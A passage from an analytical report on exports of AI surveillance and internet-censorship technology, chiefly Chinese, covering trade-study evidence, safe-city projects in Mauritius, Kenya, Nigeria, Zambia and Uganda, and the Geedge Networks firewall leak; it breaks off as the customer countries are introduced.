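US companies' own limits on exports do not seem to explain the difference. Of the 23 US companies in the dataset, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced such limits, the earliest being Microsoft's in 2018. In deals up to 2017, before any of these limits, US exports leaned even more clearly towards mature democracies, while China's tilt was weaker, at 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099. The economists also report a check that uses only the deals in Feldstein's sources. Its published figures for China are all identical to those for deals up to 2017, although the two checks should use different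 deals. One set is probably a copying error, so this check adds little support.

Chinese aid does not explain the tilt either. Countries that received more of it were no more likely to import Chinese AI, and controlling for aid barely changed the tilt. This counts against the idea that cheap credit brings surveillance to countries that would otherwise go without, but doesn't refute it, because the test uses a country's total aid, and a soft loan for one camera system would barely change that total.

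A shortage of local alternatives may matter more. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those with less domestic investment in AI bought more from China. If a country's own companies cannot build a facial recognition system, its government has to import one, and Chinese products are cheap.

### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy these systems for repression, imports should rise when people protest. Beraja and colleagues tested this with news reports of unrest from GDELT, a database that sorts events around the world by type. They followed each autocracy and weak democracy over time and asked whether it made an AI deal with China in a given year. In simplified form:

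deal this year = β × unrest, measured two years before to two years after + country effect + year effect

The country and year effects serve the same purpose as the prefecture and quarter effects in *AI-tocracy*. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a Chinese deal was 7.3 percentage points more likely in the same year. The standard error was 4.1 points, so the estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the conventional 95 percent level. Adding controls for national trends, total trade and GDP raised the estimate to 9.7 points, with a standard error of 4.8, making it just significant at that level.

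The economists also checked whether purchases had been rising before the unrest began, which would suggest some other cause. A deal was 2.5 points less likely two years before unrest than one year before, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so there was no clear earlier trend, though this compares only two years. They found no increase in deals in the two years after unrest either.

In years of unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese AI, and autocracies and weak democracies did not import more of other Chinese frontier technologies. Arms imports from China followed a pattern similar to that of AI imports, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. These results make it more plausible that governments were buying tools of control. The study's claim that the pattern is specific to Chinese suppliers is less convincing. The estimate for US exports is larger, at 11 points,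 but its standard error is 15 points, which is too imprecise to show whether American suppliers benefited as much as Chinese ones or not at all.

The measure of unrest is also broad. It counts demands, threats and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence, so a year with many angry speeches could register as a year of unrest.

The timing fits exports of proven products better than a search for a testing ground, because a contract signed in the same year as the protests leaves little time for a pilot.

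Elections deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.556 on an index of electoral quality, which is large for an index whose standard deviation across countries is 0.7. But for smart city deals alone, the fall was only 0.206, with a standard error of 0.240. Of 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 countries with fewer purchases, though a difference of four countries is weak evidence.

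The economists suggest that rulers who want more control buy surveillance equipment and weaken elections at the same time, but do not claim that the technology caused the decline. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) compares the relationship to the chicken and the egg. The decline was similar where the AI came from the United States, although that estimate is less precise. The buyer's intentions may therefore matter more than the supplier's nationality.

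### Other counts of buyers

Before the trade study, the standard source was the Carnegie Endowment's AI surveillance index, which Feldstein published in 2019. It found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies, 41 percent of weaker democracies, 41 percent of autocracies that hold elections, and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Forty of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets had the technology, which suggests that adoption depends heavily on a government's resources.

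The index records only whether a country uses AI surveillance, so a country where one police department has face recognition counts the same as one with a national network. Feldstein compiled it with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. He left out countries such as Angola, Belarus and Hungary, where he found suggestive evidence but could not verify it. Because the index relies on published sources, it probably understates use in closed societies.

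Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. Part of the increase reflects a wider definition that includes social media surveillance, which 38 countries had, but the number with facial recognition also rose, from 64 to 78. Feldstein counted 52 of the 97 countries as democracies. He also found the tools in 44 of his 67 "swing states" (about 66 percent), compared with 54 percent of all countries in the index, so countries with weak institutions were not lagging behind by 2022.

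Counts of countries using Chinese surveillance systems depend on the definition. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Greitens (2020) counted only police platforms that bring data together in a command centre, which excluded countries that had just bought some Hikvision cameras. Even by this stricter definition, at least 80 countries adopted a Chinese platform between 2008 and 2019. Huawei claimed that its own systems were used in more than 100 countries but refused to give Greitens a list.

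Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of a Chinese platform. Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt one. The finding on democracy seems to conflict with the pattern in the trade study, but the two measure different things. Greitens asked whether a country had a Chinese platform at all, while the trade study compared AI deals with China's other exports.

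*Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a study of Huawei alone by the Washington think tank CSIS, identified 73 agreements in 52 countries. Of these agreements, 71 percent were in countries that the US organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". CSIS averaged the freedom ratings over 2009–2018, which writers, including Olvera, often mistake for the dates of the agreements. The study's sources run to September 2019.

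The 71 percent figure is less striking given how many countries are partly free or not free. Freedom House rated roughly 30 percent of countries partly free and 25 percent not free in those years. Partly free countries account for 44 percent of Huawei's agreements, well above their share of all countries. Countries that were not free account for 27 percent, about what one would expect if Huawei sold without regard to freedom. Huawei's customers are thus more often flawed or hybrid regimes than closed dictatorships.

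These sources overlap, so they corroborate one another less than their number suggests. CSIS used Feldstein's index as one of its sources. The trade study took its first deals from Feldstein's bibliography and then searched the companies in Feldstein's report, and those two steps produced 84 percent of its final dataset. Only its Capital IQ search, which added 259 deals, could have found a group of suppliers that Feldstein overlooked.

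Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of AI surveillance imports for the years since 2022. The newest figures cover police diplomacy, a related activity. The Strauss Center, which published *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), reported in June 2026 that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. These agreements may lead to equipment sales, but they are not evidence that any sales took place.

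### Income or regime?

China exports AI surveillance disproportionately to autocracies, but some autocracies are rich, so this pattern does not show whether poorer countries come first. If Saudi Arabia bought a Chinese safe city system, for example, the sale would add to China's exports to autocracies but would not be evidence about poorer countries.

The trade study's main regressions control for total GDP but not for income per person. India's economy is much larger than Norway's, although the average Norwegian is far richer. Some of the apparent effect of regime could therefore be an effect of poverty.

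Many of the poorest countries may also be missing from the sample. Beraja and colleagues write that they limited their analysis to the 100 largest economies. That limit includes Nigeria but excludes most low-income states, such as Burundi, because their economies tend to be small. The main regressions seem to cover 150 countries, since their 402,300 observations equal 150 countries times 149 trading partners times 18 technologies. A sample of that size would still leave out dozens of small economies.

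The study's appendix contains something close to a test of income. To judge how important regime is, the economists repeated their analysis of China's tilt with 167 other national characteristics, one at a time. Each time they compared countries above the median with countries below it. The results for income are about as large as the result for regime:

| Characteristic of the importer | China's tilt in surveillance AI |
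| --- | --- |
| Autocracy or weak democracy | +0.222 |
| Above-median national income per person | −0.242 |
| Above-median GDP per person | −0.190 |
| Above-median share of workers in agriculture | +0.208 |
| Above-median population | +0.215 |

Chinese AI thus went disproportionately to poorer countries and to less democratic ones. The appendix gives no standard errors for the characteristics other than regime, so we cannot tell how precise those estimates are. Because the economists tested each characteristic separately, the figures do not show whether poverty would still matter among countries with the same type of regime.

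The analysis holds total GDP constant, so its comparison of rich and poor countries is partly a comparison of small and large populations. If two countries have the same total GDP, the one with less income per person must have more people. Countries with more people have more big cities, and Huawei may simply be selling to countries with many cities to monitor.

CSIS reports that income predicted the adoption of Huawei's safe cities about as well as freedom did. Lower-middle-income countries had 42 percent of the agreements but made up only a little over a fifth of the world's economies at the time, by the World Bank's classification. Upper-middle-income countries had 29 percent, close to their share of economies, and high-income and low-income countries together had the remaining 29 percent. Huawei's strongest market was therefore countries such as Kenya and Pakistan, which have large cities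 and some money to spend. CSIS's later count, *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy*, found a similar mix of incomes among buyers of Huawei's cloud and e-government services.

Only one study, Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), includes both income and regime type in the same regression. It covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion, and relates the value of Huawei's commitments to each country's GDP per person, population, level of democracy, Chinese aid and several other characteristics. Poorer countries received more, as did more populous ones and those with an existing aid relationship with China. Autocracies appeared to receive more in a simple comparison, but that difference disappeared once the regression included the other characteristics.

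This is the best available evidence that income matters separately from regime type, but it is only loosely related to AI. About 90 percent of the money went to communications projects, many of which provided ordinary telephone and internet networks. The data also cover Chinese development finance and leave out Huawei's commercial sales to rich countries, so part of the income result comes from what the data exclude. Carter and Carter contrast their finding with the trade study's and treat facial recognition as a different market. They may be right, but the trade study did not control for income per person, so nobody knows whether the tilt towards autocracies it found would remain with that control.

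The effects of Huawei's equipment depended heavily on the recipient's regime. Carter and Carter used countries that received no transfers to estimate how much digital repression each recipient would have had without Huawei. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased after a transfer, by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that gap. Democracies showed no clear or consistent change, and those with strong courts, free media and active civil societies were the least likely to misuse the equipment.

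The measures of repression are experts' ratings, and an expert who knows that Huawei built a country's network might expect more repression there. Carter and Carter checked for this bias by looking at Chinese aid and weapons, which should create the same suspicion, and found no similar increase in the ratings. Poverty may help explain which governments buy from Huawei, but their political institutions better explain what happens to the people on the network.

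## Camera systems sold to cities

Most governments keep their safe city contracts secret. The best-documented purchase is in Mauritius, an upper-middle-income democracy where auditors, members of parliament and journalists uncovered some of the details.

### One system, from bid to control room

In 2015 Mauritian officials were discussing an upgrade to the police's street cameras when Huawei sent them an unsolicited bid. The upgrade soon grew into a national safe city system, according to Kasenally's *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, which draws on interviews and public records. The government first mentioned the system publicly in its 2016–17 budget, as a project "on a pilot basis". Huawei had been selling a similar system in Nairobi since 2014, so the Mauritian project was not a first trial.

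In late 2017 the cabinet decided that the police would lease the system from Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, which would buy it from Huawei. The government avoided competitive bidding by using an exemption in the procurement law for purchases that protect national security.

China Eximbank, a state bank, lent Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million in April 2018 to cover part of its contract with Huawei, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project*. The loan runs for 20 years at 2 percent interest, with no repayments due for the first seven years, and the Mauritian government guaranteed it. In a tied loan like this, the borrower must spend the money on the lender's chosen suppliers. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a $250 million Eximbank loan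 pays for Hikvision cameras and a control centre that Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, builds and services.

The police owe Mauritius Telecom far more than the company borrowed from China. For the cameras and command centre, they agreed to pay $13 million in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13:

13 + (7 × 16.6) + (13 × 21.6) = $410 million

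A second lease, for police radios, adds $46 million. Together, the two leases cost about six times as much as the Chinese loan. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference goes to maintenance, equipment the loan did not cover, or profit.

The original plan for Mauritius's Safe City system included 4,000 smart cameras, 4,500 smartphones, 1,000 radios and a command centre to bring the information together. Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* also lists traffic checkpoints and cloud data centres. The government opened the command centre in August 2019, two months after the whole system was due. By January 2021, smart cameras had been installed at only 756 of the 2,000 planned sites, and one of seven smaller command centres was working. AidData attributes the delays to mundane problems. The planned electricity poles were unsuitable, so the police paid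 another $9.3 million for steel ones. A supplier had stopped selling some of the communications equipment, and the serial numbers on some cameras did not match the specification.

Police can use the cameras for political purposes once the control room is running. An officer watching live video can follow a march and direct colleagues by radio without knowing anyone's name. To identify the marchers, police need photographs from a police watchlist or a national identity register, and they need vehicle records to identify the owners of the marchers' cars. Once engineers connect those records to the video, police can search for a particular person long after the march is over.

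Jili writes in DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* that African safe city systems combine information from several sources, including national biometric databases. Mauritius introduced a biometric identity card in 2013. Kenya collected the fingerprints and face photographs of almost 40 million people for an identity scheme announced in 2019, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 5 of 6)*. Neither fact shows that cameras in Mauritius or Kenya can search these databases.

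It is unclear who holds the Mauritian video. The government said the police did, but police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom did. The company replied the video was in a government data centre. Kasenally lists 71 police stations that receive footage. Mauritius has one of Africa's best data-protection laws, but the prime minister can exempt the camera system from its protections on grounds of national security, defence or public security.

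When the National Audit Office asked to see the leases, the police cited a non-disclosure clause and showed it only extracts. The auditors also found 760 million rupees (about $25 million) of spending with no payment vouchers or supporting documents.

Opposition leaders and protesters in Mauritius said they feared the government would use the cameras against them, but Kasenally documents no case in which it did. The surveillance scandal before the 2024 election involved leaked recordings of phone calls. According to BTI (2026), a German foundation's index of political change, the government also tried to block social media during the campaign and then lost the election heavily.

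### Where the systems break down

Many governments have found it harder to keep the cameras working than to buy them. In 2012, before Nairobi had its Huawei system, Kenya hired the Chinese company Nanjing Les Information Technology to put cameras in the city centre for 464 million shillings, about $3.8 million. Power shortages and trouble getting into private buildings delayed the work until April 2014, and most of the cameras stopped working within months.

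Kenya's auditor-general later found that the police could not run the control room. Senior staff had travelled to China for training but spent the visit inspecting equipment. The manual was in Chinese, and the system had few controls on who could log in.

Adam Lane, a Huawei executive in Kenya, has used a common defence among suppliers, saying that the company develops, installs and maintains the technology while the police decide how to use it. Jili considers this misleading because it leaves the supplier with no responsibility for the consequences. The Nanjing Les contract also shows that this division of labour can fail in practice, since a police force that cannot operate its own control room depends on the contractor's staff.

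Nigeria's failure was much more expensive. In 2010 it signed a $470 million contract with ZTE for a national police communications system, including about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos. According to AidData's record of the project, the network lay idle for years because it cost too much to run. Vandals damaged it badly, and drivers knocked down many of the cameras. By the end of 2020 Nigeria had nonetheless paid China Eximbank $92 million in principal and $89 million in interest. The government had announced a plan to revive the system in 2018.

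Zambia bought two systems, with different results. One was Huawei's Smart Zambia project, which combined data centres, broadband and online government services with some surveillance. *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) found that the surveillance part had stalled by 2019–20 and never went beyond limited pilot zones. In 2022, after a change of government and a debt default, Zambia cancelled the unspent part of the loan for the project's second phase.

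ZTE built the other Zambian system for the home affairs ministry. The government cancelled the $210 million contract in 2013 over corruption allegations, then revived it in 2016 with a $178.5 million loan from China Development Bank, according to AidData. The new government halted other digital projects but kept this one because it was 98 percent complete, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022). The government has since opened the national command centre.

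These failures limit what a supplier can learn from its customers. ZTE could not have gathered much useful video from Nigerian cameras that were switched off or lying in the road. But police may still be able to use a partly working system against political opponents. Deterring crime across a city takes thousands of working cameras and a competent police force, while officers can monitor a demonstration with a few cameras around the main square.

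### What eleven governments spent

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, a March 2026 study of 11 countries by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, is the most comprehensive count of spending on these systems in Africa. Its editors, Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi, say the total is at least $2 billion, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million.

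The researchers worked from incomplete public accounts for nine of the countries and found no figures for the other two. They had used procurement notices, export licence records, company press releases and news reports for an earlier study in the same series, the Institute of Development Studies' *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023). These sources omit secret purchases, so the true total is probably higher.

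However, some of the money counted did not buy AI surveillance. The Nigerian figure refers to the 2010 ZTE contract, which TechAfrica News (2026) describes as central to the country's spending. The project consisted of cameras, a telephone network with capacity for 1.5 million lines, a video-conferencing system, police databases and emergency phone numbers. Nigeria therefore ranks as Africa's largest buyer of facial and number-plate recognition largely because of a contract that paid for a lot of ordinary telecommunications.

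The Mauritian figure is the sum of the two 20-year leases, so much of that money has yet to be paid. Kenyan spending is also hard to measure, because some contracts bundle surveillance with other services and researchers must decide how much of each contract to count. A 2019 deal with Huawei for Konza, a planned city near Nairobi, was worth $172.9 million and covered a data centre and cloud services as well as cameras, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

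The next table divides the study's three national figures by current population, in round numbers. For comparison, it also includes the ZTE contract in Zambia and Uganda's Huawei system, which cost $126.2 million according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018).

| Country | Income class | Spending | Population | Per inhabitant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
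| Mauritius | Upper-middle | $456 million | 1.25 million | $365 |
| Zambia | Lower-middle | $210 million | 22 million | $9.50 |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | $219 million | 58 million | $3.80 |
| Uganda | Low | $126 million | 52 million | $2.40 |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | $470 million | 240 million | $2.00 |

Mauritius has committed more than 180 times as much per person to its camera system as Nigeria has, partly because the Mauritian figure covers 20 years of lease payments and the Nigerian figure covers a single construction contract. The Chinese loans are a fairer comparison, and they still differ 35-fold, at about $59 per person in Mauritius and $1.70 in Nigeria. The gap in cameras is wider, with one planned for roughly every 310 people in Mauritius and one provided for every 120,000 under Nigeria's contract.

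Small countries pay more per person because even a small police force needs a control centre. National averages also don't show how unevenly governments place the cameras. Huawei's first system in Nairobi had about 2,000 cameras, or roughly one for every 2,200 residents, so people there live under far more surveillance than the Kenyan average.

Even so, these figures contradict the idea that the poorest people are the most heavily equipped with surveillance. The order of purchase doesn't support it either. Uganda, the only low-income country in the table, was still asking its parliament for the money in September 2018, after the other four had signed their main contracts. Nigeria and Kenya did buy large systems before Mauritius, which is richer, but AidData records that Mauritius had already signed a Chinese loan for street cameras in 2005. Five countries are too few to establish a rule,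 but they suggest that price and the ability to borrow matter more than a supplier's wish to start with the poorest.

### Political use in Uganda, Zambia and Kenya

The best-known report of Huawei helping African governments against their opponents is about intercepted messages and phone tracking, not cameras. In August 2019, Josh Chin, Joe Parkinson and Nicholas Bariyo reported in The Wall Street Journal that Huawei technicians had personally helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. According to the article, reprinted in Kaieteur News (2019), the technicians helped intercept encrypted messages and social media, and used mobile phone data to track people's movements. The reporters' sources included senior security officials who had worked directly with the technicians.

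DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) summarizes allegations that Huawei engineers helped Ugandan authorities get into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and opposition politician better known as Bobi Wine. The authorities then disrupted concerts they feared would become political rallies. In Zambia, technicians reportedly helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police tracked and arrested the bloggers.

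Huawei denied the report. In a letter to the newspaper, its lawyer wrote that the article was "neither a fair nor a responsible representation" of the company's business, Xu Klein reported in *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. A spokesman for Uganda's president called the allegation "totally false" and asked, "Why spy on Bobi Wine?", according to an AFP report in SecurityWeek. Zambia's government spokeswoman called the article malicious.

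The Zambian denial is hard to believe. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points to a Facebook post from four months before the denial, in which the ruling party said that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" four anti-government bloggers, whom police arrested. The party had no obvious reason to invent Huawei's part in the arrests, though it might have exaggerated its technical abilities to frighten its critics. The Ugandan case relies more heavily on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

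The reporters found no evidence that the technicians were spying for Beijing or that Huawei's executives in China knew about the work. They also found no particular feature of Huawei's network equipment that made the spying possible. The article is evidence that a supplier's local staff helped with repression. Writers often cite it in arguments about cameras, but it contains no evidence that either country's safe city cameras were used for that repression.

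The evidence on cameras themselves is strongest for Uganda. The government justified its camera system by citing a series of murders, whose victims included a former police commander, a former member of parliament and several Muslim clerics. Opposition leaders suspected another purpose, and Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", the South China Morning Post reported.

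Their fears soon looked reasonable. In November 2020 Wine's arrest during the presidential campaign set off anti-government protests and riots in which more than 50 people died. Ugandan police said they were using the camera network to find suspects, and Quartz reported that they had arrested more than 800 people. It is unclear from these accounts how many arrests depended on footage, how many of those involved a face match, and how many of the people arrested had looted or attacked someone.

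In April 2026, Wakabi, who also directs CIPESA, told the civil society alliance CIVICUS that Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. This may well be true, but Wakabi did not cite a case in which a face match led police to a named opponent.

No comparable evidence has emerged about Zambia's cameras. Police arrested the bloggers while the ZTE system was still in its early stages, so street cameras are unlikely to have contributed much to the arrests.

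Kenya is harder to judge because police had other ways to find protesters. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the 11-country study, describes monitoring of the anti-government protests of 2024 and 2025. But many protesters organised openly on social media, and Kenya's Nation newspaper reported in October 2024 that security agencies had wide access to call and location records held by Safaricom, the country's largest telephone company. Safaricom says it releases customers' data only when the law requires it.

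Safaricom also built Nairobi's camera system with Huawei. When police pick up a protester at home, the protester therefore cannot easily tell whether police used a camera, a phone record or an informant to find them.

Officials also use the cameras for private ends. The Africa-China Reporting Project described a traffic officer in Nairobi who reportedly used the system to look for loan defaulters. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* cites reports of police selling personal data from the cameras to criminals. These cases are not political repression, but they show that little stops an officer from searching for someone without a good reason.

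### Effects on crime and protest

Roberts, Wakabi and their colleagues found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced serious crime or terrorism in any of the 11 countries. The cameras' supporters have offered mostly anecdotes and simple comparisons. Uganda, for example, said in its loan request that cameras had helped investigate and prosecute "some cases" since 2015, but gave no number.

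EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* reports Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 in the areas of Kenya its technology covered. Jili, citing Kenyan police statistics, writes that crime later rose in areas with the systems.

Neither figure shows whether the cameras affected crime. Crime in Nairobi could have fallen or risen for many other reasons, and a new emergency control room may increase recorded crime simply because more people call the police. A convincing test would compare neighbourhoods that received cameras with similar ones still waiting for them. Governments have installed these systems in phases, so someone with access to police records could probably run that test.

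In 2019, Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evidence on ordinary street cameras, most of it from Britain and the United States. Crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras relative to areas without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and the review found no significant reduction in violent crime. That is discouraging for Uganda and Kenya, which bought their systems largely in response to murders and terrorism, though the cameras could still help against theft.

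There is even less evidence on how the cameras affect protest. Wakabi says that activists and journalists have become less willing to attend protests because they fear arrest later. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it in Africa. Kenyans held some of the largest protests in their country's recent history in 2024, ten years after Huawei began installing cameras in Nairobi, and Ugandans protested in Kampala in 2020, when the city already had them. The cameras may still have kept some people at home.

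Beraja and colleagues found that police AI reduced unrest in China. But Chinese police have the officers, working networks and identity records to act on the software's output, so the same cameras may not have the same effect in a city where half of them are broken.

### Why governments want them

Governments keep buying camera systems even though they often disappoint. In March 2025, Ugandan police asked for another $62 million to extend theirs, according to Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025). Jili argues that African governments buy the cameras because they have pressing problems and few affordable ways to deal with them. They face crime, terrorism, weak police forces and voters who want visible action. A Chinese company offers finance, equipment, installation, training and maintenance in a single package, and buying it is faster and politically easier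 than reforming the police.

Kenya is Jili's main example. In September 2013 militants from al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group, killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. The attack exposed serious failures in the security services, and the government used it to justify a larger camera system. Building one showed frightened citizens that their leaders were doing something. Demand for cameras predated the attack, however. The governing coalition had promised them in its manifesto for the March 2013 election, as GISWatch notes, and the Nanjing Les contract is older than the manifesto.

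Jili (2026) applies the same reasoning to American policy in an October essay, *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*. He argues that officials in Washington misunderstand why the technology spreads. They warn of hidden security risks and Beijing's ambitions, while buyers are thinking about local crime and tight budgets. Many governments also see the warnings as geopolitically motivated and hypocritical, since Western companies and security agencies have long been part of the trade in spyware and surveillance tools.

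Jili acknowledges that governments may buy the systems for legitimate reasons and then use them to monitor protests or reward favoured vendors. Kenya's rushed loan arrangements weakened competition and public scrutiny. Jili's earlier paper for DFRLab addressed the American fear of espionage. It found no evidence from Kenya, South Africa or Uganda that Chinese authorities and Hikvision had worked together to steal data, though it did not rule this out. The paper recommends that the United States offer affordable and safer alternatives and help with data-protection rules.

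The financing records support part of this criticism. Uganda planned to borrow $104 million from Standard Chartered, a British bank, toward the cost of its Huawei system. In 2017, Zambia signed a $78.6 million loan agreement with Citibank's British branch for its ZTE system. Policymakers who treat these networks as a purely Chinese project would overlook the Western banks that help pay for them.

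Jili's account fits Mauritius less well, because Huawei made the first approach there. Several of Kasenally's interviewees found such a system hard to justify on an island with little serious crime. A government's demand also does not always reflect a public need. Zambian finance officials told Li that Huawei's prices for Smart Zambia were inflated, citing an email system that cost nearly $2.5 million for 12,000 users. They said they could do little because the president wanted the project. Other interviewees saw the project as a showpiece for the 2016 election and alleged that senior ministers stood to receive informal commissions.

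A cheaper and safer American alternative might appeal to a government that wants to reduce crime, but it would appeal less to ministers who profit from an inflated contract or to a ruler who wants to watch the opposition.

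## Internet monitoring and blocking sold as a service

A government can monitor what people do online by installing equipment only in the data centres and exchange points that carry the country's internet traffic, whereas police need thousands of cameras to watch a city's streets. The monitoring equipment can cover everyone with a phone, including people who never go near a protest.

### What the equipment can read

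Data crosses the internet in small packets. Each packet starts with a header, which contains the numerical addresses of the sender and recipient, and the content comes after it. An ordinary router reads the header and passes the packet on. Deep packet inspection also examines the content, so the operator can set rules based on it. A rule might log every visit to a news site, slow down video calls or block any connection to a banned app.

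Encryption hides a web page's content but usually not the site's name. When someone opens an encrypted page, the phone first looks up the site's numerical address, often without encryption. It then sends the site's name to the server, because one server may host thousands of sites, and that name is usually unencrypted too. Inspection equipment can compare the name with a list and cut the connection before the page loads. Newer software can encrypt the name, but many sites don't support this yet, and a censor can block connections that use it.

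| Connection | What the network operator can see | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unencrypted web page | The site, the page and anything the user types | Nothing |
| Encrypted web page | Usually the site's name, plus the time and amount of data | The page and anything the user types |
| VPN | The VPN server's address, plus the time and amount of data | The sites the user visits |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server, often abroad, which passes it on. The network operator can no longer see which sites the person visits, but can still detect the tunnel. Engineers can subscribe to the VPN and record its servers' addresses. They can also recognize many VPN programs by the sizes and order of the first packets in a connection, whatever those packets contain.

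A mobile phone company also knows which SIM card each connection belongs to and which mast is serving it. Police could combine those records with packet inspection to list everyone who used the messaging app Signal near a square on a given evening, without reading any messages.

### The exports of around 2011

The first well-documented wave of exports came to light during the Arab uprisings. In August 2011, Wall Street Journal reporters entered an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli that the French company Amesys had equipped. The sale later led to a criminal case in France. The activist group Telecomix published logs from web-filtering devices in Syria made by the American company Blue Coat, which said it had believed the devices were going to Iraq. Narus, an American subsidiary of Boeing, had sold inspection equipment to Egypt's state telephone company.

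Egypt and Syria were lower-middle-income countries at the time, and Libya was upper-middle-income. None was the first to use this kind of equipment. The American telephone company AT&T had installed Narus equipment in San Francisco by 2003, in what Mark Klein, a former technician, described as a secret room for the National Security Agency.

China is a better example of early repressive use in a poorer country. In 2006, when the World Bank still classed the country as lower-middle-income, the computer scientists Richard Clayton, Steven Murdoch and Robert Watson showed that China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, cut connections that contained banned words. But the Chinese government was censoring its own population, and no foreign supplier was using China to perfect a product for richer customers.

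### A company that grew out of the Great Firewall

Equipment alone goes out of date because VPN makers keep changing their software. In The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025), Keith McManamen, an analyst at Psiphon, which makes a free tool for getting around censorship, said that internet providers used to buy off-the-shelf software, load a list of banned websites and do nothing more. Now, he said, a government can pay a company to send a team to install the system on the providers' networks.

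The best-documented company of this kind is Geedge Networks, whose co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is often called the "father of the Great Firewall". Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces the company's origins to a national laboratory that Fang set up in 2008. In 2012, some of its staff formed a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences called MESA, short for Massive Effective Stream Analysis. Geedge was founded in 2018. Zheng Chao, one of MESA's first members, became its chief technology officer, and many of the laboratory's supervisors and students are named in the company's code records.

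This information comes from a leak of more than 100,000 internal documents. A group of journalists, human rights organisations and technical researchers spent most of a year studying them and published its findings on 9 September 2025. Two days later, the activist group Enlace Hacktivista released the whole collection, about 600 gigabytes. Roughly four-fifths is an archive of installable software, and the rest includes manuals, support tickets, code and research files. Tong and Cai (2025) note in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* that the collection contains little about prices or contract terms and no explicit orders from the Chinese state.

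The code is good evidence that the leak is genuine. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a copy of Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway. They found quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads traffic, then detected the same quirks in parts of the Great Firewall. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the match covers only one of the three known systems the Great Firewall uses to send false answers to address lookups. Geedge's technology is therefore one part of China's national censorship system, and other suppliers or agencies presumably provide the rest.

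The gateway sits inside the networks of internet providers, where it can scan, filter or block traffic. Two programs, Cyber Narrator and TSG Galaxy, let officials search the resulting records for VPN users and issue new blocking rules. The wider package includes location tracking, reputation scores for users and tools for planting malware, according to The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China's Great Firewall?* (2025). Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* also describes a feature that floods a website with traffic until it fails. Some of the features in the package may never have been used.

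Geedge's engineers install the system, then manage and update it remotely from China. Local officials choose what to block through a simpler program, so they do not need to understand how the inspection works. The company's staff reverse-engineer popular VPNs to find ways of recognising them, and one set of documents lists nine commercial VPNs as "resolved", The Globe and Mail reported.

Geedge also limited how long customers could run its software, using a licensing tool from a subsidiary of Thales, a French defence company. Customers with a time-limited licence therefore depend on Geedge to keep using the software, whereas someone who has bought a Huawei camera does not depend on Huawei in this way. Thales replied that the gateway does not need its tool to function and that the tool has nothing to do with surveillance.

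### What the system did in four countries

InterSecLab, the research group that led the technical analysis, identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers, along with a fifth country it could not name.

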